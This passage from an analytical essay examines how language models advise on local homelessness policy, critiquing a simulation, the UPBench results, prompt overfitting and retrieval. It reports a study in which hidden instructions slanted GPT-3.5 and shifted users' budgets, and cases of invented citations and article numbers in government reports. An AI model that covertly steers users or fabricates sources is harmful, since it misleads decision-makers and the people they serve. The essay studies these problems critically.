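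The model doesn't account for the policies' scale either. The same limit of 0.03 applies to 92 flats and to 600 vouchers, and the change affects all the homeless agents, including those the real policy wouldn't reach. Aguilera and colleagues also assumed that the city carries out every policy perfectly. In Johannesburg, some promised shelter beds turned out to be occupied, which can't happen in the model.

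Some values in the table are hard to defend. Begging satisfies the need for employment as much as education does. Stealing clothes satisfies the need for self-esteem more than leisure does. A homeless agent can satisfy its need for sleep only by sleeping on the street, and no action satisfies its need for family.

The starting levels are equally strange. With no policy, homeless agents averaged about 0.96 out of 1 for safety needs, which include money and work, and 0.94 for esteem. All six policies raised both averages by roughly 0.03. The researchers could have tested an irrelevant policy, such as repainting the city's benches. If the changes DeepSeek-R1 made for that policy had produced the same gains, the gains from the housing policies would not be evidence that those policies help.

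### Maslow's needs and the Capability Approach

The benchmark and the simulation use different standards. Le Coz and colleagues chose the Capability Approach for the benchmark partly because it goes beyond theories, such as Maslow's, that put material needs first, but in the simulation they scored the policies on Maslow's needs.

The Capability Approach is concerned with what people are able to do, and satisfaction can be a poor guide to that. Sen argued that people who have been deprived for a long time often learn to want less. Someone who has given up on finding a home might say they are fairly content with a hostel, even though their options are no better. The simulation also doesn't measure practical reason, one of the two capabilities that the experts favoured most. Nor does it measure safety from assault, which is part of bodily integrity and which GPT-4.1 favoured, because "safety"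 in the simulation means clothes, money, work and education.

The results don't clearly support the idea that Maslow's list favours a model that prioritises survival. In Scenario 1, GPT-4.1's policy led by 0.057 in belonging, the category closest to affiliation, but by only 0.023 in physiological needs. The mismatch between categories makes the scores hard to interpret, but it doesn't explain why GPT-4.1's policy scored higher.

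The choice of outcome can change which policies look good. When Aguilera and colleagues used the original version to measure wealth inequality, giving homeless agents a home increased it by about 3.5%, roughly as much as fining agents who slept on the street or committed minor crimes. Judged only by wealth inequality, the two policies look equally bad, but few people would agree with that conclusion.

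### Checking judgements against known results

A simulation needs validation, which means checking that its results are accurate enough for its purpose. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, found that researchers who use language models in social simulations often neglect validation, and many judge only whether the agents' behaviour seems believable. Their review mainly concerns simulations in which a language model controls each agent. In the Barcelona simulation, DeepSeek-R1 only edits a table, which makes the simulation easier to inspect because anyone can see which values changed, but its accuracy still needs checking. Aguilera and colleagues checked believability by adjusting the original values until the agents' behaviour in trial runs looked typical.

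A better check would test the simulation against policies that a city has already tried. If a programme moved 200 people into flats and researchers recorded how they fared, the simulation should roughly reproduce those results before anyone uses it to choose between an expert and a model.

The same method could test experts and models directly, without a simulation. Researchers would describe programmes that someone has evaluated and ask each judge for the probability that each programme worked. A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the average of:

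- (probability given − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the programme worked and 0 if it didn't, and a lower score is better. In the policing review, 42 of the 59 tests reported a noteworthy fall in crime. Someone who knew only that success rate and said 71% every time would score about 0.21. An expert or a model would have to score lower than that to show they can tell good programmes from bad ones. The programmes would have to be recent, because a model may have read the published results of older ones.

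Such a test would cover only the factual part of a disagreement. If the Johannesburg expert and GPT-4.1 both predicted that a consumption site would prevent ten deaths a year and that a policing surge would prevent 50 robberies, they could still rank the two policies differently. Someone would have to decide which outcome matters more, and the people who sleep near the drug scene would have a strong claim to be consulted.

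## Risks of relying on locally prompted advice

A charity that names its city and describes local conditions in a prompt can still get bad advice from a language model. The model may apply a rule that doesn't exist in that city, or it may agree with local experts only because someone kept adjusting the prompt until it did. Researchers have measured some of these risks, though rarely in homelessness policy, and have tested few of the remedies.

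### Wrong local rules

*Can AI Reason Like an Urban Planner?* introduced UPBench, a set of 405 planning scenarios with an American and a Chinese version, and tested 25 models on it. A panel of five planning academics and practitioners assessed answers that required professional judgement. On governance questions, which cover topics such as zoning, permits and the powers of different authorities, the models scored 93.3% when they only had to recognise a correct statement, but 76.3% when they had to apply rules to a case.

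The researchers attribute the lower score to "regulatory hallucination", in which a model invents a requirement by mixing rules from different places or periods. The scores are weak evidence for this, because accuracy across all subjects in the test also fell between the same two kinds of question, from 89.6% to 76.2%. Models therefore applied governance rules about as well as other planning knowledge.

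The published example doesn't contain an invented rule either. The model has to mark as true or false the statement that towns usually grow without clear planning guidance. The expected answer is "false" because China has policies for townships and rural areas, but the statement doesn't mention China. A model that answered "true" may have assumed a different country or none at all.

Most of the 25 models were small ones that anyone can download, and the researchers expect leading models to do better. But if a model misapplied even one rule in ten, a charity would need to check every rule its plan depended on.

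Lucau and Voicu (2026), in *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?*, looked more closely at local facts by giving six models 15 Romanian law proposals and asking them to write, in Romanian, the most likely official reasons for each. Another model scored the results against the official memoranda on a scale from 1 to 5.

The models did best on proposals that carried out European Union directives or changed procedures, averaging 4.53. Such laws follow familiar templates. The models averaged only 3.93 on a proposal to reserve money for a particular religious institution, an issue that depended more on domestic politics. The gap is larger than it looks because the judging model never gave a score below 3.

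Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 4.45 for covering the official arguments but 4.09 for getting the facts right. These scores are only a rough guide, since longer answers tended to score higher. The model produced the right kinds of argument, but with invented article numbers, wrong dates or incorrect references to institutions. Such errors could easily mislead a charity. For example, a model could correctly state that Johannesburg must house some people after an eviction, but cite the wrong judgment.

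### Tuning a prompt to ten expert answers

Anyone who has an expert's answers can keep rewriting a prompt until the model matches more of them. With only ten scenarios, much of the improvement may be luck.

Suppose that a model agrees with an expert 50% of the time in the long run, whatever the wording of the prompt, and that each new wording produces a fresh set of answers. A single wording has about a 5.5% chance of matching the expert in at least eight scenarios out of ten. The chance that at least one of 20 wordings will do so is:

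- 1 − (1 − 0.055)²⁰ ≈ 0.68

The table shows what happens when a researcher keeps the wording with the highest score.

| Wordings tried | Average score of the best wording | Its average score on new scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 68% | 50% |
| 10 | 74% | 50% |
| 20 | 79% | 50% |
| 50 | 84% | 50% |

After trying 20 wordings, the researcher could report 79% agreement even though the model's advice was no closer to the expert's than before. In practice the effect would be smaller, because similar wordings produce similar answers, so 20 of them might amount to only five or ten independent attempts. A larger test would also reduce the effect. With 120 scenarios, the best of 20 wordings would average about 59% agreement.

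The usual remedy is to hold out the expert's answers to some scenarios before writing any prompts. The researcher uses the remaining answers to choose a wording, then tests it on the held-out ones. Eren and colleagues held out countries in the same way when they optimised their cultural prompts. The researcher should run the final test only once, because revising the prompt after seeing the result would tune it to the held-out scenarios too.

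Ten scenarios are too few to split into one set for choosing the prompt and another for testing it. If an expert ranked all 40 of a city's local scenarios, the researcher could use 20 for each. The result would still be imprecise, since ten matches out of 20 are compatible with a true agreement rate from about 27% to 73%.

Held-out scenarios also can't show whether a prompt only reflects one expert's preferences. An instruction to favour policies that build social ties would raise agreement with an expert who likes such policies, even in new scenarios, without adding any knowledge of the city. Testing the prompt against a second expert's rankings would help detect this problem.

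The UPBench researchers ran a similar risk when they developed an automatic judge to score the models' answers. They tried nine versions of its instructions and compared each version's scores with the expert panel's on 60 scenarios. The correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.67, and the researchers kept the version with the highest correlation. They don't report testing that version on other scenarios.

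The nine correlations average 0.54. If every version's true correlation were 0.54 and the errors in the nine estimates were independent, the highest would still reach about 0.68 by luck. All nine versions scored the same scenarios, so these errors are probably correlated and luck explains less of the result than this calculation suggests. A different version had the smallest average error, so the choice of best version also depends on the measure.

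### Advice that looks well informed

A model can mention Plaça de les Glòries and 92 container flats and still recommend the kind of policy it would have recommended anywhere.

Benavides Cantos and Garrido-Merchán required models to justify each item in their social budgets in one or two sentences. Some models mainly cited sums of money, while others mainly described programmes. Both styles can make a budget seem carefully considered, but GPT-4o divided the money almost the same way for Spain and Germany, which a reader who saw only one of its budgets couldn't have known.

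Lucau and Voicu argue that an answer with the right terms and structure discourages people from checking its facts, a related problem they call the "competence trap". They haven't tested this, but they suggest an experiment with legislative staff. Nobody seems to have tested whether local details in particular make people trust poor advice more.

*Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence that a model can influence how people divide a budget. In the study, 299 American Democrats and Republicans acted as a city's mayor and divided money among public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. They made a first budget, discussed it with GPT-3.5 Turbo and then made a final one. Hidden instructions gave the model a liberal slant, a conservative slant or neither.

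The table shows how the budgets changed, in percentage points, when the model's slant was opposed to the participant's party.

| | Democrats with the conservative model | Republicans with the liberal model |
|---|---|---|
| Education | −5.7 | +5.0 |
| Welfare | −2.7 | +3.4 |
| Public safety | +3.0 | −6.6 |
| Veterans' services | +5.5 | −1.8 |

Some of these changes might have happened after any conversation, so the researchers compared them with the changes among people who talked to the neutral model. The clearest differences were in education and veterans' services for Democrats, and in education and public safety for Republicans.

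All the participants wrote down their own budget before asking for advice, but this didn't fully protect them. Noticing the bias didn't seem to reduce its effect either. People who reported knowing more about AI were slightly less affected, though the experiment can't show that their knowledge was the reason. Nearly half of the participants asked for the model's opinion on how to divide the money, while only a fifth asked for facts.

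The participants were members of the public with nothing at stake, and the researchers had deliberately biased the model. An ordinary model's preferences are probably weaker, and an experienced official may be harder to sway. But an official might not recognise a bias that has no obvious link to a political party. Examples include GPT-4.1's preference for policies that protect life and health, and a model's tendency to assume American institutions or to underestimate differences between places.

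Workplace habits can also increase a model's influence. In *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services*, a Los Angeles policymaker feared that an AI tool's output might become "a suggestion or a preference that becomes a rule" among staff. Case managers often make decisions quickly and under stress. The policymaker had also seen people follow guidelines because they thought they didn't know the history behind the guidelines.

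### Invented sources in government documents

In June 2026 the US Department of Health and Human Services told organisations funded by its Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program to teach "body literacy", an understanding of how a healthy body works. Its funding notices cited seven references to support this. A lawyer for groups that challenged the notices in court found serious faults in five of the references, according to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026).

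Two of the articles did not exist. The other three had real authors, but the journals cited had never published those articles. Similar articles that the lawyer found by the same authors did not support the department's claims. For example, the notices cited a study of infection rates among adults with several sexual partners as evidence about teenagers' decisions.

Judge Christopher Cooper wrote in August that references like these are "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The errors are typical of a model's, but they don't prove that a model wrote the references.

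The law helps to explain why the department needed the references. Congress reserved 75% of the programme's money for approaches that rigorous research had shown to work, but according to the notices, the country had almost no standards for teaching body literacy. A charity can face similar pressure when a funder demands local evidence. If nobody has studied rent vouchers in Macau, a model asked for such a study may invent a convincing reference.

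A Deloitte report to a Canadian provincial government on a shortage of nurses and doctors cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*). *Fake citations, nonexistent studies* (Bhattacharya, 2026) describes five cases that embarrassed governments. These cases show that false references can get past official review, but not how often they do.

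When a model cites a real local law but applies it to the wrong people, the error is harder to notice than a made-up reference, which is fairly easy to catch by searching for the title. Someone checking the citation would find that the law exists and might look no further.

### Places with less text and fewer experts

The UPBench results suggest that models serve some countries better than others. On average, models from American developers scored 13.6 points higher on the American version than on the Chinese one, while models from Chinese developers scored 1.7 points lower. The researchers attribute the difference mainly to training data.

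Three of the eight American models account for most of the 13.6-point gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest difference, scoring 91.1% on the American version and 47.2% on the Chinese one. It recognised only 40.7% of the correct statements in the Chinese version, while a Qwen model with just 0.6 billion parameters recognised 90.1%. A technical fault, such as answers in a format the scoring software couldn't read, seems a more likely explanation than such poor knowledge of China.

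All eight American models did better on the American version, so the advantage is probably real, but for five of them it was small, between 1.3 and 4.2 points. China has an enormous amount of published text. The gap could be larger for a place with much less, but UPBench covers only two countries and can't show this. Lucau and Voicu suggest that limited training data about Romania contributed to the errors they found, but they had no other country for comparison.

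A place that little has been written about may also have few people available to check a model's advice. The homelessness study had no expert rankings for Macau, so its agreement scores couldn't be used to tell whether models gave worse advice there.

The same problem occurs within cities. Los Angeles policymakers described their records on homeless people as messy and often inaccurate. One feared that if a matching tool relied on those records, clients of agencies with poor records would miss out on housing. Another said that outreach teams reached Hispanic people less often than their share of the homeless population would suggest. Adding such records to a prompt could make a model's advice more local but still leave out the people services already miss.

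### Retrieval from local plans

Researchers have tested whether retrieval makes answers more accurate, but they still know little about how it affects the quality of local policy advice. In the test by Mathur and colleagues, retrieval helped only slightly and sometimes supplied a law from the wrong country.

In *Mapping and Comparing Climate Equity Policy Practices Using RAG LLM-Based Semantic Analysis*, Choi (2026) used GPT-4o-mini with retrieval to answer questions about American cities' climate plans. The prompt told the model to give page numbers and to write "I don't know" when it was uncertain.

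A planner can use the page numbers to look up the original text and check whether it supports the answer, but they don't show what the search missed. For Tampa, GPT-4o-mini wrote that the plan had a list of actions on page 146 but that the passages it received did not include the actions. Choi took this as a sign that the plan lacked detail, but it may also be that the search retrieved the page announcing the list and not the pages containing it.

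The system also suggested actions by comparing each city's plan with similar plans elsewhere. Choi did not check the system's findings against a human reading of the plans. In an earlier study, the method it was based on found 79.5% of relevant policies. Because the system looks for gaps, missing a policy can lead it to recommend something the city already does.

Some suggestions were odd. The list for Las Vegas included support for shared commuter vans and a study of transport needs, although none of the five most similar cities had adopted either, according to the system's own figures. The system compared cities only by the actions in their plans, so cities it rated as similar could have very different budgets, laws and climates.

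South Bend's climate plan shows why a city might have good reason to leave out an action. According to the plan, the most effective measures are often not the most feasible, so the city gave priority to those it could achieve and afford. If the city had rejected an expensive measure, the system could still present the omission as a gap.

Retrieval also can't help much where no local plan exists. Choi found plans for 192 (55%) of 346 cities with more than 100,000 people, and about three in ten of those plans predated 2020. A homelessness charity in a small town might have no plan for a model to search, or only one that no longer reflects the town's rules and budget.

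### The CRAFT principles

*The CRAFT principles for the responsible use of large language models* (Fourie, Manicom and de Villiers-Botha, 2026) proposes five principles for policymakers. The table adds an example of how a homelessness charity might apply each one.

| Principle | Recommended practice | Possible use by a charity |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Decide what the model is for, choose the tools deliberately and remain able to work without them | Use the model to look for objections to a plan, and let staff choose the plan |
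| Rigour | Check its output against original sources and human expertise | Read the housing rule that the advice depends on |
| Accountability | Make a named person answerable for each decision | Have the project's director sign the recommendation |
| Fairness | Identify who is missing or misrepresented and consult other sources | Ask people who sleep outside what they would choose |
| Transparency | Disclose how people used the model, with more detail if it affected the substance | Tell the funder that a model helped rank the options |

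Fourie and colleagues at Stellenbosch University in South Africa warn that models can perform worse for countries and communities with little training data. They followed their own rule on transparency by disclosing that a model had drafted their summary table. They have not tested whether policymakers who adopt their principles make better decisions.

The court case offers some support for rigour, since someone found the faults in the references by checking them one by one. Accountability might encourage such checks, though a director who has never worked in the city may not know which claims are doubtful. Transparency lets the public see how an organisation reached a decision, but it may do little to reduce a model's influence. In the experiment by Fisher and colleagues, recognising the model's bias didn't seem to protect people from it.

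### What Los Angeles policymakers would accept

The Los Angeles researchers interviewed 13 people who influence how the city's homeless services allocate housing. The researchers showed them an algorithm that used past records to assign each homeless person to a queue for a particular type of help. The algorithm was not a language model, but the interviews give some idea of when officials might accept automated advice.

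After the interviews, five of the policymakers viewed using AI to match people with housing positively, seven had mixed views and one opposed it. Most wanted a person to keep making the decisions, with the tool as an extra source of advice. They disagreed about what counts as fair. Some preferred that racial groups receive housing at equal rates, while others thought this overlooked differences in need.

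Letting staff overrule the algorithm may be a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The researchers told the policymakers that the algorithm could help about 300 more people leave homelessness, but this estimate assumed that staff would follow every recommendation. Staff who could overrule it might correct its mistakes or reject good advice, and nobody has measured which would happen more often. They might also rarely overrule it, especially if they were short of time.

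Several policymakers suggested a more modest tool that would tell caseworkers which housing their clients qualified for. One also wanted it to flag missing forms. A language model with the current rules might be able to do this. Its answers would be easier to check than a policy recommendation because a caseworker could compare each condition with the written rule. However, one policymaker doubted that the city's records contained all the necessary information.

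A city could test how much control staff keep over decisions by having them record their own choice in every case, then showing them the model's advice in a randomly selected half and letting them revise their decision. Comparing the final decisions in the two halves would show how much the advice influenced staff. Following up on the people affected would show whether the advice helped them find and keep a home.
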